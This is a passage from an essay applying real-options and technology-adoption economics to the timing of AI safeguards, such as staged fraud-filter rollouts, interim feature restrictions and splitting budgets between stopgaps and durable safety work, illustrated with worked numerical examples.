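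The idle wait is the worst plan because it adds fraud losses and removes no risk. Staging saves $38,000 compared with an immediate full release, and faster detection and rollback save far more. The first stage should last roughly as long as the company needs to notice a fault. If the company can catch a fault in two hours, a two-hour stage would cost about $1,600 in fraud and prevent nearly $4,000 of expected damage, while a three-day stage would cost much more than it saves.

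How long a staged release takes to reveal a fault depends on how common the fault is. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day, a 5 percent stage handles 50,000 of them. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, the company has a 95 percent chance of encountering it within about 30,000 requests, which takes about 14 hours. If it affects one in a million, the same chance takes 60 days at 5 percent but only three days at full scale. A small stage is therefore good for catching frequent faults, like the one that brought down CrowdStrike's customers, but nearly useless for rare ones. The company has to rely on targeted tests and on complaints after the full release to find those.

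Staging the filter has a weakness that staging a patch mostly lacks, because criminals blocked on one account may try others until they reach one outside the first stage. The filter would then prevent less than 5 percent of the fraud, and its early results would make it look less effective than it is. The company can reduce this problem by assigning linked accounts to the same stage or by starting with the riskiest accounts, though starting with the riskiest gives it less evidence about honest users.

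Rolling back a safeguard also reopens the hole it closed. A company should therefore keep the previous filter ready to run or, if there was no previous filter, an interim restriction. Being able to switch off rules individually also helps, because a fault in one then doesn't force the company to disable the rest.

Some safeguards can't be rolled back, such as those built into open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A safeguard that runs on customers' devices may fail in a way that stops it from receiving the correction, as CrowdStrike's did. Such safeguards need more testing before release and a staged rollout to limit damage that nobody can reverse later.

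## Real options and the value of waiting

An administrator who delays a patch gives up some protection in the hope of learning something first. Economists call the ability to invest later, without having to, a real option. Waiting has value if the cost of acting can't be recovered and new information might change the decision. Safeguards often meet both conditions, since the developer can't recover the installation cost and may soon learn how well the safeguard works. But the harm it would prevent continues in the meantime, and the safeguard may be obsolete by the time the developer learns whether it works.

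### Deciding after the news

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with an imaginary widget factory that costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

If the firm builds today, it can expect revenue worth $1,100 and a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory looks profitable now.

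The gain from waiting is $86. On average, the firm saves $113.60 by not building a factory that would have been worth less than it cost. It saves another $72.70 by paying a year later, and it loses the $100 from the first widget. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost $100 would exceed the savings, and the firm should build at once.

Waiting would also be a mistake if the news couldn't change the decision. Suppose the price will move to either $110 or $90. The firm would build at either price, so waiting would lower its expected profit to $273. And if the firm could always get its money back, it could build now and sell the factory if the price fell. McDonald and Siegel (1982) note in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that waiting has no value when the firm is certain to recover its cost. A company that rents a filter by the month therefore has much less reason to wait than one that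 pays $600,000 to install its own.

### How much an investment must be worth

In Pindyck's example, the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel let the value of the investment keep changing at random, so there is always more to learn. Pindyck derives their rule again in his paper, and it became a standard result through the textbook he later wrote with Avinash Dixit. The firm should invest as soon as V reaches:

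V* = β/(β − 1) × I

where β (beta) is the positive root of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − (r + λ) = 0

The symbols have these meanings, with all rates per year:

- V is what the investment would be worth if the firm made it today, before subtracting its cost. For a safeguard, this is the harm it would prevent over its useful life minus its running costs.
- I is the cost that the firm can't recover.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes.
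- α (alpha) is the expected growth rate of V.
- r is the discount rate.
- λ is the rate at which the opportunity disappears while the firm waits. An opportunity that lasts two years on average has a λ of 0.5.
- β measures how strongly the value of the opportunity responds to V. If V rises by 1 percent, the opportunity gains about β percent.

While the firm waits, the opportunity is worth A × V^β, where A is a constant. The quadratic equation sets β so that this value grows just fast enough to compensate the firm for the delay (r) and for the risk of losing the opportunity (λ). At the threshold, waiting and investing must be equally good, so A × V*^β = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate with V there, or the firm could do better by moving the threshold a little. This gives βA × V*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges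 to the formula.

Here r and λ appear only as a sum, as they do in the formula for a filter's value. McDonald and Siegel derive this result for opportunities that may vanish. They mention an innovator who holds back a product until a rival's better version makes it useless. A developer that holds back a stopgap runs much the same risk.

Pindyck uses an r of 4 percent and a σ of 20 percent. If V has no expected growth and the opportunity lasts forever, β is 2, and the investment must be worth at least twice its cost. So the firm should not spend $600,000 today on something worth $1.1 million. The next table shows how the required multiple of the cost falls when the opportunity may disappear and rises with volatility.

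| Average life of the opportunity | σ = 20% | σ = 50% | σ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 2.00 | 4.92 | 14.4 |
| Two years | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| Six months | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.63 |

At 20 percent volatility, an opportunity that lasts six months on average needs to be worth only about 10 percent more than it costs to justify investing now rather than waiting. The required margin is larger at higher volatility, but it is still less than a tenth of what it would be if the opportunity were not short-lived.

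### Applying the rule to a filter

In this formula, λ covers only what can end the opportunity before the company deploys, so it includes calendar ageing but not exposure to attackers. If a successor would make the filter pointless, λ should also include the successor's arrival rate.

The invented filter costs $600,000 to install, yields a net benefit of $150,000 a month and lasts six months on average. Suppose no successor is coming and the filter ages only with calendar time. Then V is $1.8 million a year divided by 2.04, or about $882,000. This is 1.47 times the cost, so the company should deploy the filter now if σ is 20 or 50 percent. It should wait if σ is 100 percent, which means V changes by about 29 percent in a typical month. V could be that volatile for a new safeguard whose coverage nobody has measured.

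Now suppose the filter loses effectiveness only through exposure to attackers. V is the same, but the opportunity no longer disappears, so the required value goes back up to $1.2 million. The company should wait even at the lowest volatility in the table.

Calendar obsolescence thus removes most of the reason to wait for news. It also lowers V, so a short life doesn't make a filter a better purchase. If the filter never became obsolete, it would be worth $45 million, 75 times its cost, and would easily pass even the strictest test in the table. But a short life lowers the value of deploying less than it lowers the value of keeping the decision open. At 20 percent volatility, the right to decide later about a filter worth exactly its $600,000 cost is worth $150,000 if the opportunity is permanent and about $22,000 if it lasts six months.

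Pindyck warns that when no traded asset shares an investment's risks, theory doesn't determine which discount rate the firm should use. A fraud filter has this problem because no traded asset tracks its value. But the discount rate hardly matters for a short-lived opportunity. Raising r from 4 to 10 percent lowers the required multiple from 2.00 to 1.56 if the opportunity lasts forever, but only from 1.104 to 1.102 if it lasts six months.

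A more serious problem is that the formula assumes news arrives gradually. A developer often learns a lot at once, for instance when a team of testers reports its results. Suppose the filter's net benefit is either $250,000 or $50,000 a month, with equal probability, and a test will show which. If the company deploys now, the expected profit is still $300,000, ignoring discounting. If it waits, it will install the filter only after a good result, for a profit of $900,000, provided the filter isn't obsolete by then.

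| Time until the test result | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $381,000 |
| 2 months | $322,000 |
| 3 months | $273,000 |

The company should wait if the test result will come within about 2.4 months, and otherwise deploy now. If the filter lost no value while the company waited and no successor was coming, waiting would be worth $450,000 however long the test took. Because the filter may last only six months, the company should estimate when it will learn something that could change its decision, rather than just expect to know more later.

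### Wait-and-see security spending

In 2003, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn used real options to explain why sensible managers might hold back part of a security budget until attackers break in. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues retell their example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which.

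Hiring them now has an expected net value of $440,000. If the company waits a month and hires them only if the savings turn out to be high, the expected value is $600,000. The option to wait is therefore worth $160,000. The company loses $120,000 in expected savings during the month, but it avoids a 50% chance of wasting $560,000.

In this example, waiting can cost no more than one month of ordinary savings. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, describe the strategy as waiting for a non-catastrophic incident, but the company can't count on the incident being non-catastrophic. Suppose the consultants would also prevent a $20 million breach that has a 1 percent chance of happening each month. They would then save another $200,000 a month on average, which would make them well worth their fee even at the lower level of savings.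 The news could no longer change the decision, and a month's delay would cost $320,000.

Better information can also make waiting unnecessary. Gordon and colleagues suppose that the company joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, and can then predict the savings with 85 percent accuracy. It should hire the consultants immediately if the predicted savings are high and wait a month if they are low, which raises the expected value to $646,000. AI developers that share jailbreaks and test results might also be able to act sooner.

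Companies seem to wait for a breach before they spend. The American retailer Target had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in security before its 2013 breach. Afterwards, it told investors it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in more secure payment cards and card readers. Gordon and colleagues see this as an example of wait-and-see spending.

A company's decision to wait is weak evidence that waiting was the right choice, because a company that had underestimated the risk would also have waited. Gordon and colleagues interviewed executives and found that they gave little, if any, thought to losses that fall on others. A company that counts only its own losses will overestimate the value of waiting. The error could be large for a chatbot, because fraud victims bear most of the harm.

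Two later models count losses from the start. Tatsumi and Goto (2010), in *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, study how a firm should respond as the threat grows or shrinks. Goto and Tatsumi (2016), in *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle*, explain the mechanism and add an attacker. The threat changes at random, and until the firm invests, its expected losses are proportional to the threat. Goto and Tatsumi deliberately focus on the cost of waiting, since an attack may come before the firm invests. Their rule still contains β/(β − 1), so the firm should wait until the benefit exceeds the cost by some margin.

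Tatsumi and Goto found that a firm facing a growing threat makes a larger investment later, while a firm facing a shrinking threat makes a smaller one immediately. This is probably because the firm chooses the size of its investment as well as the date, and a growing threat makes it worth waiting to make a larger investment.

Growth has a different effect when a developer has one particular filter and can't choose its size. Suppose the invented filter's net benefit grows by 5 percent a month because the threat is growing, and σ is 20 percent. The company should then deploy slightly sooner, once the current net benefit reaches about $105,000 a month, compared with $113,000 if there is no growth. Growth raises the required multiple from 1.10 to 1.46, but it also raises the filter's value to $1.25 million, or 2.08 times its cost, which more than offsets the higher multiple.

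Chronopoulos and colleagues instead model a firm deciding when breach costs are high enough that it should shut down. The firm earns a steady income, and its breach costs vary at random for as long as it operates. It can't buy protection whenever it likes, because new security controls become available at unpredictable times.

In their numerical example, a firm that faced no uncertainty would close for good when breach costs reached 27 units. At 20 percent volatility, the firm would wait until costs reached 45, because the rise might be temporary and it couldn't reopen. If the firm can reopen once a new control arrives, it suspends operations sooner.

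This last result supports using an interim restriction while a better filter is in development. Turning off one feature of a chatbot is easier to reverse than closing a business, so the developer needs less certainty before it acts. In the model, the firm pays for the breaches itself, so a developer would also have to count the losses of users and fraud victims.

### When the harm is irreversible

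Environmental economists developed a related idea. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied choices that can permanently destroy something, such as building on a wilderness. If planners expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they should be more reluctant to build than if they expect to learn nothing more, because they can build later but can't undo the damage.

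Leaving a wilderness undeveloped keeps future options open. But an AI system without a safeguard can do irreversible harm while the developer waits, so the developer may have to deploy one early to keep its options open.

Suppose a company learns there is a 10 percent chance that a new chatbot feature can reveal dangerous instructions. Testers will find out in a month whether it can. If the feature is dangerous and stays on, criminals will copy the instructions within that month and eventually cause $20 million of harm, even if the company turns the feature off later. Restricting the feature costs honest users $300,000 a month. The company is planning for the next year.

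If the company had to make one decision for the whole year, it would leave the feature on, because the expected harm is $2 million and a year's restriction would cost $3.6 million. But the company can restrict the feature for a month and then decide again. The first month costs $300,000. If the feature turns out to be dangerous, the company restricts it for the other 11 months, which adds $330,000 on average. The total expected cost is $630,000, so the company should restrict the feature now.

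The prospect of learning from the test makes the restriction $2.97 million cheaper. That prospect is worth nothing if the company leaves the feature on, because by the time the test ends it will be too late to prevent any harm. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses the term quasi-option value for the value of learning if one has preserved what is at stake. In this example, the company preserves it by restricting the feature.

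Irreversible harm doesn't always justify acting early. Suppose the $20 million of harm were instead spread evenly over the year and stopped whenever the company restricted the feature. The first month's expected harm would be only $167,000. Leaving the feature on until the test result arrived would have a total expected cost of about $497,000, less than the $630,000 for restricting it now. The first month's harm would still be irreversible, but too small to justify the restriction. The company should restrict the feature at once if more than 15 percent of the harm would happen in the first month.

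The safeguard may have irreversible costs of its own. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a policy that reduces irreversible damage, which is a reason to act, but has sunk costs, which are a reason to wait. The economist Sims notes that the effect of the sunk costs is often larger. In the original chatbot example, the company should still restrict the feature immediately if setting up the restriction costs less than $1.37 million. If it costs more, the company should leave the feature on, though it might later regret that choice.

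A company can therefore reduce the value of waiting by making its safeguards easier to reverse. If it can switch a restriction on and off with little work, it can protect users while it learns. Some damage is still hard to reverse, such as when honest users leave during the first month and don't come back. The company should include the expected loss from those departures in the set-up cost.

### Options that nobody exercises

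According to Tewari's summary, the strategy researchers Adner and Levinthal objected in 2004 that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, its possible losses are limited, and it will face a meaningful decision in the future. Many things that managers call options may fail this test.

Postponing a safeguard can go wrong in several ways. The engineers who were going to install a filter may have moved to another project, leaving the company with no practical way to deploy it. The company's potential losses may be very large if it waits with nothing in place. And if nobody is responsible for returning to the question, the company may never deploy the safeguard, even though nobody decided against it.

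The risk of forgetting to revisit a decision can change whether waiting is the right choice. In the example of Gordon and colleagues, waiting is worth $600,000 if the company reconsiders after a month, but nothing if it forgets, because it then never hires the consultants. Hiring them now is worth $440,000, so the company should wait only if it is at least 73 percent sure that it will reconsider.

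A company that postpones a mitigation can set a fixed review date to make sure it eventually decides whether to deploy. It should say in advance who will decide, what it expects to know by then, and which results would lead it to deploy. It also has to reserve the engineers and money for deployment, because a review is of little use if the company can no longer act on its conclusion.

Managers can also postpone a review, so the company should decide in advance what happens if the date passes without one. Suppose it hires the consultants automatically after a month unless somebody decides against it. The company then still expects to gain $320,000 if the review is missed, so waiting is the better choice if it is only 43 percent sure of holding the review. The same default would suit a filter that is ready to install, but it would be risky for one with known faults because a missed meeting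 could put an unsafe filter into use.

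## Adopting now when better safeguards are expected

In the examples so far, a company that waited learned more about a safeguard it already had. A company may also wait because it expects a better safeguard. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a firm should buy the best machine on the market if it expects better ones to follow. Their answers need some adjustment for safeguards, because much of the harm during the wait falls on people outside the company.

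### Waiting for a large enough improvement

In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, Balcer and Lippman (1984) consider a firm that can't influence technical progress. It can buy the best technology available today or keep what it has. It expects several improvements but doesn't know when they will come, and it revises its expectations as time passes without one. Balcer and Lippman show that the firm should buy once its own technology lags behind the best by more than a certain amount. A small improvement might earn back its price and still be a poor purchase, because the same money could buy a larger improvement later.

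They also show that a firm may sensibly buy a technology it has already turned down. If nothing better has appeared for a long time, the firm may conclude that nothing better is coming soon.

The same can happen with the invented filter, which costs $600,000 to install, brings in $150,000 a month and lasts six months on average. Suppose the successor has a 60 percent chance of arriving at month 2 and will otherwise arrive at month 14. Installing the filter today has an expected value of about −$122,000. If month 2 passes without the successor and the filter still works, the successor is 12 months away, and installing the filter then has an expected value of about +$178,000.

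Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster progress raises the gap a firm should wait for. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and gave a numerical example in which the claim fails. Several other models support the claim under their own assumptions. In *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress* (Roche, 2007), a firm is slower to upgrade when progress is faster or more volatile. In *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021), a firm that can invest in an existing technology or wait for a breakthrough waits longer if the breakthrough would be more valuable. But *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, 2015) describes earlier work in which uncertainty about future versions can hasten investment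 in the current one. Expected progress is usually a reason to wait, but a company would need to do the calculation to know whether that holds in its own case.

Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for the idea that expected improvements strongly influence buyers. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, and by 1968 it accounted for only 12 percent of the country's steel capacity. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the technology to mature. That could explain the delay, but it doesn't show that 15 years was the right length of time to wait.

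### One purchase or several

*Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) models a firm that can't reverse its choice of technology, while improvements arrive at random times and in random sizes. The firm should adopt as soon as the best available version passes a threshold. If it can switch only once, that threshold is higher than the level at which adoption first becomes profitable.

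The reason is easiest to see in a simpler version. Pólvora (2012), in *Optimal Value of a Firm Investing in Exogeneous Technology*, lets the firm switch once, at a fixed cost, and makes every improvement in the technology the same size. Suppose improvements arrive at a constant rate a, and each adds u to the monthly benefit of switching. Let G be the monthly benefit from today's version minus rI, the monthly interest on the installation cost. Switching now is worth G/r. Waiting for one more improvement is worth (G + u)/r, multiplied by a/(r + a) to account for the delay. The two are equal when G = au/r, so the firm should switch once:

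monthly benefit ≥ rI + au/r

For a safeguard, this rule can give absurd results. Suppose the invented filter never failed, a better version came out every five months on average, and each version added $50,000 to the monthly benefit. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the company should, under the rule, wait until a filter is worth $1.006 million a month. That would take 18 more versions, or about seven and a half years, and the company would have no protection in the meantime.

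The wait is so long because the company can buy only one filter and must then keep it forever. If it can replace the filter when the next version arrives, it only has to compare the installation cost with the benefit until then. That benefit is $150,000/(0.01 + 0.2), or about $714,000, so installing today puts the company $114,000 ahead of waiting. Before using one of these models to justify a delay, a developer should check whether it has only one chance to choose. It can usually replace a filter on its own servers many times, but it may have only one chance with a safeguard built into a device that customers never update.

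Farzin and colleagues also studied a firm that can switch several times. They concluded that it should follow the ordinary profit test for every switch except the last, but Doraszelski later found an error in this result. According to Hoppe, the firm should wait longer than the test implies even when it has several switches left. Being able to replace a safeguard therefore weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it.

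### Buy every version, skip one, or buy the old one later

Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, add learning. New technologies arrive at random and turn out to be more or less profitable, and a firm that adopts the current one can benefit more from the next. Roche describes the four strategies that come out of their model. A safeguard developer might use each of them in different circumstances:

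- **Install every version.** This suits a company that can install filters cheaply, or one for which each filter makes the next easier to install.
- **Skip the stopgap and install the successor.** This makes sense if the successor is close and the stopgap would contribute little to it.
- **Install the stopgap and keep it.** The company should do this if the successor adds less than it costs to install.
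- **Wait for the successor, then buy the older filter.** A supplier may cut the price of its old filter once the new one is out.

Learning also makes the best choice depend on earlier ones. Two companies that face the same threat and are considering the same new filter may rightly decide differently because only one of them installed the previous version. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos note that, in this model, a firm may adopt what is available even though something more valuable may follow.

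### Deploy, pilot or wait

Tewari's two-date model of businesses adopting AI combines learning, waiting and upgrades. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

The technology has quality m₀ today. Its quality at the second date, M, is uncertain and has an average of μ. The firm's own skill at using it is k₀. In each period, the technology brings in A × skill × quality, where A reflects the size of the task. Full deployment costs I, and δ discounts the second period. The three choices are worth:

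deploy = Ak₀m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

pilot = −p + δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

wait = δE[max(Ak₀M − I, 0)]

E stands for the average over all possible values of M. A firm that deploys earns money in both periods and gains skill d from running the system. Its upgrade capture, ρ, is the share of the technology's improvement that it gets without paying for a new installation. A firm that waits sees how good the technology has become and deploys only if deploying is profitable. A pilot costs p and earns nothing in the first period, but it raises the firm's skill by ℓ before the firm makes the same decision.

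Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when:

k₀ × P(Ak₀M > I) > ρ(k₀ + d)

P(Ak₀M > I) is the chance that a firm that waits will later want to deploy. A firm that waits benefits from progress only if it later deploys, while a firm that has already deployed benefits only to the extent of its upgrade capture. If the firm learns nothing from running the system (d = 0), the condition is that the chance of deploying later is greater than ρ.

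A pilot is at least as good as waiting when:

p ≤ δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(Ak₀M − I, 0)]

The right-hand side is how much the extra skill raises the value of the later decision. A polished demonstration isn't worth paying for if the firm learns nothing from it that it can use later.

The next table applies these formulas to Tewari's illustrative numbers, with one unit equal to $1 million. Deployment costs $2 million, a pilot costs $120,000, and today's quality is 1.

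| Expected quality later | Deploy, ρ = 20% | Deploy, ρ = 80% | Pilot | Wait | ρ at which deploying becomes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −$174,000 | +$54,000 | −$103,000 | $0 | 66% |
| 1.8 | −$98,000 | +$358,000 | +$117,000 | +$14,000 | 48% |
| 2.4 | +$16,000 | +$814,000 | +$726,000 | +$160,000 | 73% |

When expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the pilot gains $609,000 and deployment with 20 percent upgrade capture only $114,000. The most the firm should pay for a pilot rises from $223,000 to $686,000. The last column falls and then rises because moderate progress helps a system that can absorb upgrades, but very fast progress helps the pilot even more. Tewari found this pattern in numerical examples and doesn't claim that it always holds.

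### Adding the harm during the wait

Tewari subtracts business lost to competitors from the values of waiting and piloting, and a developer can subtract harm to outsiders in the same way. But if the deployment formula already includes the benefit of preventing that harm in the first period, also subtracting the harm from the values of waiting and piloting would count it twice.

This example uses the middle row of the table, where upgrade capture is 20 percent. It assumes that the second date is six months away and that, until then, outsiders lose $50,000 a month that the safeguard would have prevented. The pilot only flags suspicious requests, so it prevents none of these losses. An interim restriction would prevent 80 percent of them and cost honest users $50,000 in total.

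| | Tewari's business case | With harm during the wait | With an interim restriction during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −$98,000 | −$98,000 | −$98,000 |
| Pilot | +$117,000 | −$183,000 | +$7,000 |
| Wait | +$14,000 | −$286,000 | −$96,000 |

With the harm included, deployment moves from last place to first. Its value is still negative, but the alternatives are worse. Adding the restriction makes the pilot the best option again, because the restriction removes most of the harm while the company learns. Without a restriction, the pilot beats deployment only if its results arrive within about 4.3 months.

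The example counts harm only up to the second date. Counting later harm would usually strengthen the case for deploying now, because a company that waits may find the new technology disappointing and never deploy anything.

### Reusing parts of the stopgap

The value formula for a stopgap assumed that the company would pay the full cost of its successor either way. If the successor can reuse a share s of the stopgap's setup, the company saves sI when it installs the successor, and the stopgap's value becomes:

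value = (b/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − I(1 − s)

With the successor due at month 5, the hypothetical filter loses about $91,000 if none of its setup is reused. Reusing 40 percent of the setup saves $240,000, for a net gain of about $149,000. The filter breaks even if about 15 percent of the setup is reused ($91,000/$600,000). If the successor's arrival time is instead exponentially distributed with a mean of five months, the loss without reuse is $191,000 and the break-even share rises to 32 percent. Reusing 40 percent then gives a net gain of about $49,000.

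Whether 40 percent is realistic depends on what the $600,000 buys. One possible breakdown is:

| Part of the setup | Cost | Reused | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and connections to the product | $150,000 | two-thirds | $100,000 |
| Labelled examples of attacks | $100,000 | half | $50,000 |
| Training reviewers and setting up appeals | $100,000 | nine-tenths | $90,000 |
| Tuning thresholds, filter-specific code and load tests | $250,000 | none | $0 |
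| Total | $600,000 | 40% | $240,000 |

Review staff and an appeals process tend to carry over because people need to examine doubtful cases whichever filter flags them. Logging carries over if it records the data the successor will need. In the fraud example, the stopgap examines single messages and the successor examines whole conversations, so a company that stores only the blocked messages will have to collect much of its data again. It should also keep the surrounding conversation where privacy rules allow.

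Labelled attacks lose value as criminals change their methods, though old ones are still useful for checking that a new filter blocks what earlier filters blocked. Thresholds rarely carry over, because a score of 0.8 from one filter doesn't mean the same thing as 0.8 from another. Rules that engineers wrote for one model's behaviour may also become useless when the model changes.

The company should discount the saving if the successor might have an entirely different design. If there is a 50 percent chance that nothing will carry over, expected reuse falls to 20 percent and the gain falls to about $29,000. Building for reuse can also cost more at the start, and Tewari warns that modular systems can be slower and more complex. In the original example, the company could spend up to $149,000 extra to achieve 40 percent reuse.

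High upgrade capture can save even more, because the company may not need to install the successor at all. Suppose the successor would cost $600,000 to install and bring in $300,000 a month for an expected six months. Its net value at month 5 is $1.2 million. The company could instead load a new version into the old filter's framework at no cost, which would restart its six-month expected life and capture 60 percent of the improvement. The updated filter would bring in $240,000 a month, or $1.44 million. That is $240,000 better than buying the successor, so deploying the stopgap now is again worth about $149,000. Deploying it would break even at an upgrade capture of about 43 percent.

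### What the company learns from deployment

Tewari separates what a firm learns from running a system at full scale, which is a reason to deploy, from what it learns in a pilot, which is a reason to experiment. A pilot that flags requests without blocking them can show how often a safeguard's filter makes mistakes, how many cases reviewers can handle, and whether the company can get the data it needs. It can't show how criminals respond to being blocked. The company can learn that only by enforcing the filter, which lets criminals start learning too.

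Tewari recommends using pilots to answer questions that will still matter after the underlying model changes, such as how to measure quality and which cases need human judgment. A month spent finding the best wording for one model's instructions may produce nothing useful for its successor.

The company also needs to know when it has learned enough to decide. Hoppe describes a 1982 model by the economist Richard Jensen in which a firm observes signals about a new technology and adopts it once it is confident enough. Suppose a company thinks a filter has a 50 percent chance of being good, and that a good filter passes a weekly check 80 percent of the time while a bad one passes 40 percent. The chance that the filter is good rises to 89 percent after three passes, but only to 57 percent after two passes and a failure.

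If each check costs money, the firm should keep checking until its confidence is either high enough to adopt the technology or low enough to give up on it. Sometimes it will give up on a technology that would have paid off. With a safeguard, another week of checking also means another week of harm, so the company should require less confidence before deploying it, unless an interim restriction is in place.

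### Splitting a budget between stopgaps and durable work

Money and staff time spent on stopgaps aren't available for more durable work, such as safeguards meant to last longer and research that future safeguards will rely on. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) addresses a similar problem on a larger scale, asking how to divide AI safety work between scenarios where human-level AI arrives within 20 years and scenarios where it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

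The early case is less likely, but it leaves less time for anyone to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of resources adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work is then worth ten times as much on top of 10 units as on top of 100. He compares the value of extra work on the two cases by multiplying three ratios, and takes the median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

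- The early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because researchers can see more clearly what it will need.
- The later case will receive 10 times as many resources in total.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially. In this model, past effort matters instead of total effort, and the median estimate is that the later case has received three times as much as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

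Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two, but the estimates vary too much to show where. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 153. The estimates also date from 2015, and researchers today would probably put much more weight on the early case. But the argument about later resources doesn't depend on those numbers, and it applies to a single company's budget.

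Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on research. It sees a 20 percent chance that a serious threat arrives this year, when only quick measures will help, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives later, when only durable ones will. Under the same assumption about returns, if no more money is coming, the company should split the budget in proportion to the probabilities, with $200,000 for quick measures. If it will add $2 million for durable work in later years, it should spend 20 percent of the combined $3 million, or $600,000, on quick measures now. If it will add $9 million, it should spend the whole $1 million on quick measures. A company that expects its safety budget to grow should therefore spend more of today's budget on quick measures than it would if it considered only the probabilities.

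This applies best to research whose difficulty nobody knows. For a filter that is ready to install, the company knows the cost and can use the value formula instead. The split also changes if some work helps in both cases, such as building the reusable parts of a stopgap.

Another reason to put off part of the durable work, according to some safety researchers, is that future AI may do it much faster. They think people should concentrate on making the first such systems safe to use, and on problems that are hard to automate but whose solution would let AI do the rest. One such problem might be deciding what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour.

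In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Byrnes rejects the broader claim that researchers should save their resources for the period just before very powerful AI arrives. He agrees that they will know more by then, but expects them to be in a severe rush. Some work, such as developing new concepts, persuading others and testing complex tools, takes calendar time however many people do it. Organisations also can't hire unlimited numbers of skilled people at short notice. Early findings can influence how developers build AI. If researchers wait, they may discover that the whole approach is wrong when it is too late to change it.

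How much of the work is calendar-bound makes a large difference. Suppose a durable safeguard needs 10 months of a team's work, and AI will make the team five times as fast from month 6. The last two columns assume that AI can't speed up four of those 10 months, for example because the team has to watch how users behave.

| Plan | Finished if AI speeds up all the work | Finished if four months can't be sped up | Team time in the second case |
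|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | month 6.8 | month 6.8 | 6.8 months |
| Start everything at month 6 | month 8 | month 11.2 | 5.2 months |
| Do the slow part now and the rest from month 6 | does not apply | month 7.2 | 5.2 months |

If AI can speed up all the work, deferring it delays the safeguard by only 1.2 months and reduces the team's time on it from 6.8 months to two. If AI can't shorten four months of the work, the delay grows to 4.4 months. For a safeguard that would prevent $300,000 of harm a month, that delay loses $1.32 million of protection. Doing those four months of work first and deferring the rest loses only $120,000 of protection and saves as much of the team's time as deferring everything.

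The team could use the free time to install a stopgap. That work can't wait for better AI in the same way, because a system that arrives in month 6 can't prevent fraud in the first five months.

Forecasts of AI's help may also be wrong. Suppose a team finishes the slow part and then waits for the speed-up, which doesn't come until month 12. The team won't complete the safeguard until month 13.2, although it could have finished without AI by month 10. So the company should set a date by which the team will start the remaining work, with or without AI's help.

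## How attackers, users and competitors respond

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes their behaviour when the company switches a safeguard on. The hypothetical filter prevents $240,000 of harm a month and costs $90,000 a month to run. If the criminals it blocks move to another feature of the chatbot and still do 30 percent of that harm, the filter prevents only $168,000 a month. Over an expected life of six months, with no successor coming, it then produces a net loss of $132,000 instead of a net gain of $300,000. It breaks even only if no more than about a fifth of the harm moves elsewhere.

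### Waiting to see where attackers strike

When British banks began to require PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines and used stolen card numbers for remote purchases (Böhme and Moore, 2010). The banks had not foreseen how quickly the criminals would switch. Böhme and Moore call this pattern the iterated weakest link. Attackers use the easiest way in, the defender closes it, and the attackers move on to the next easiest.

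In one model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each with a matching defence. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. In each round, the defender decides which defences to buy, then the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. The attacker knows the true cost of every attack, while the defender has only estimates.

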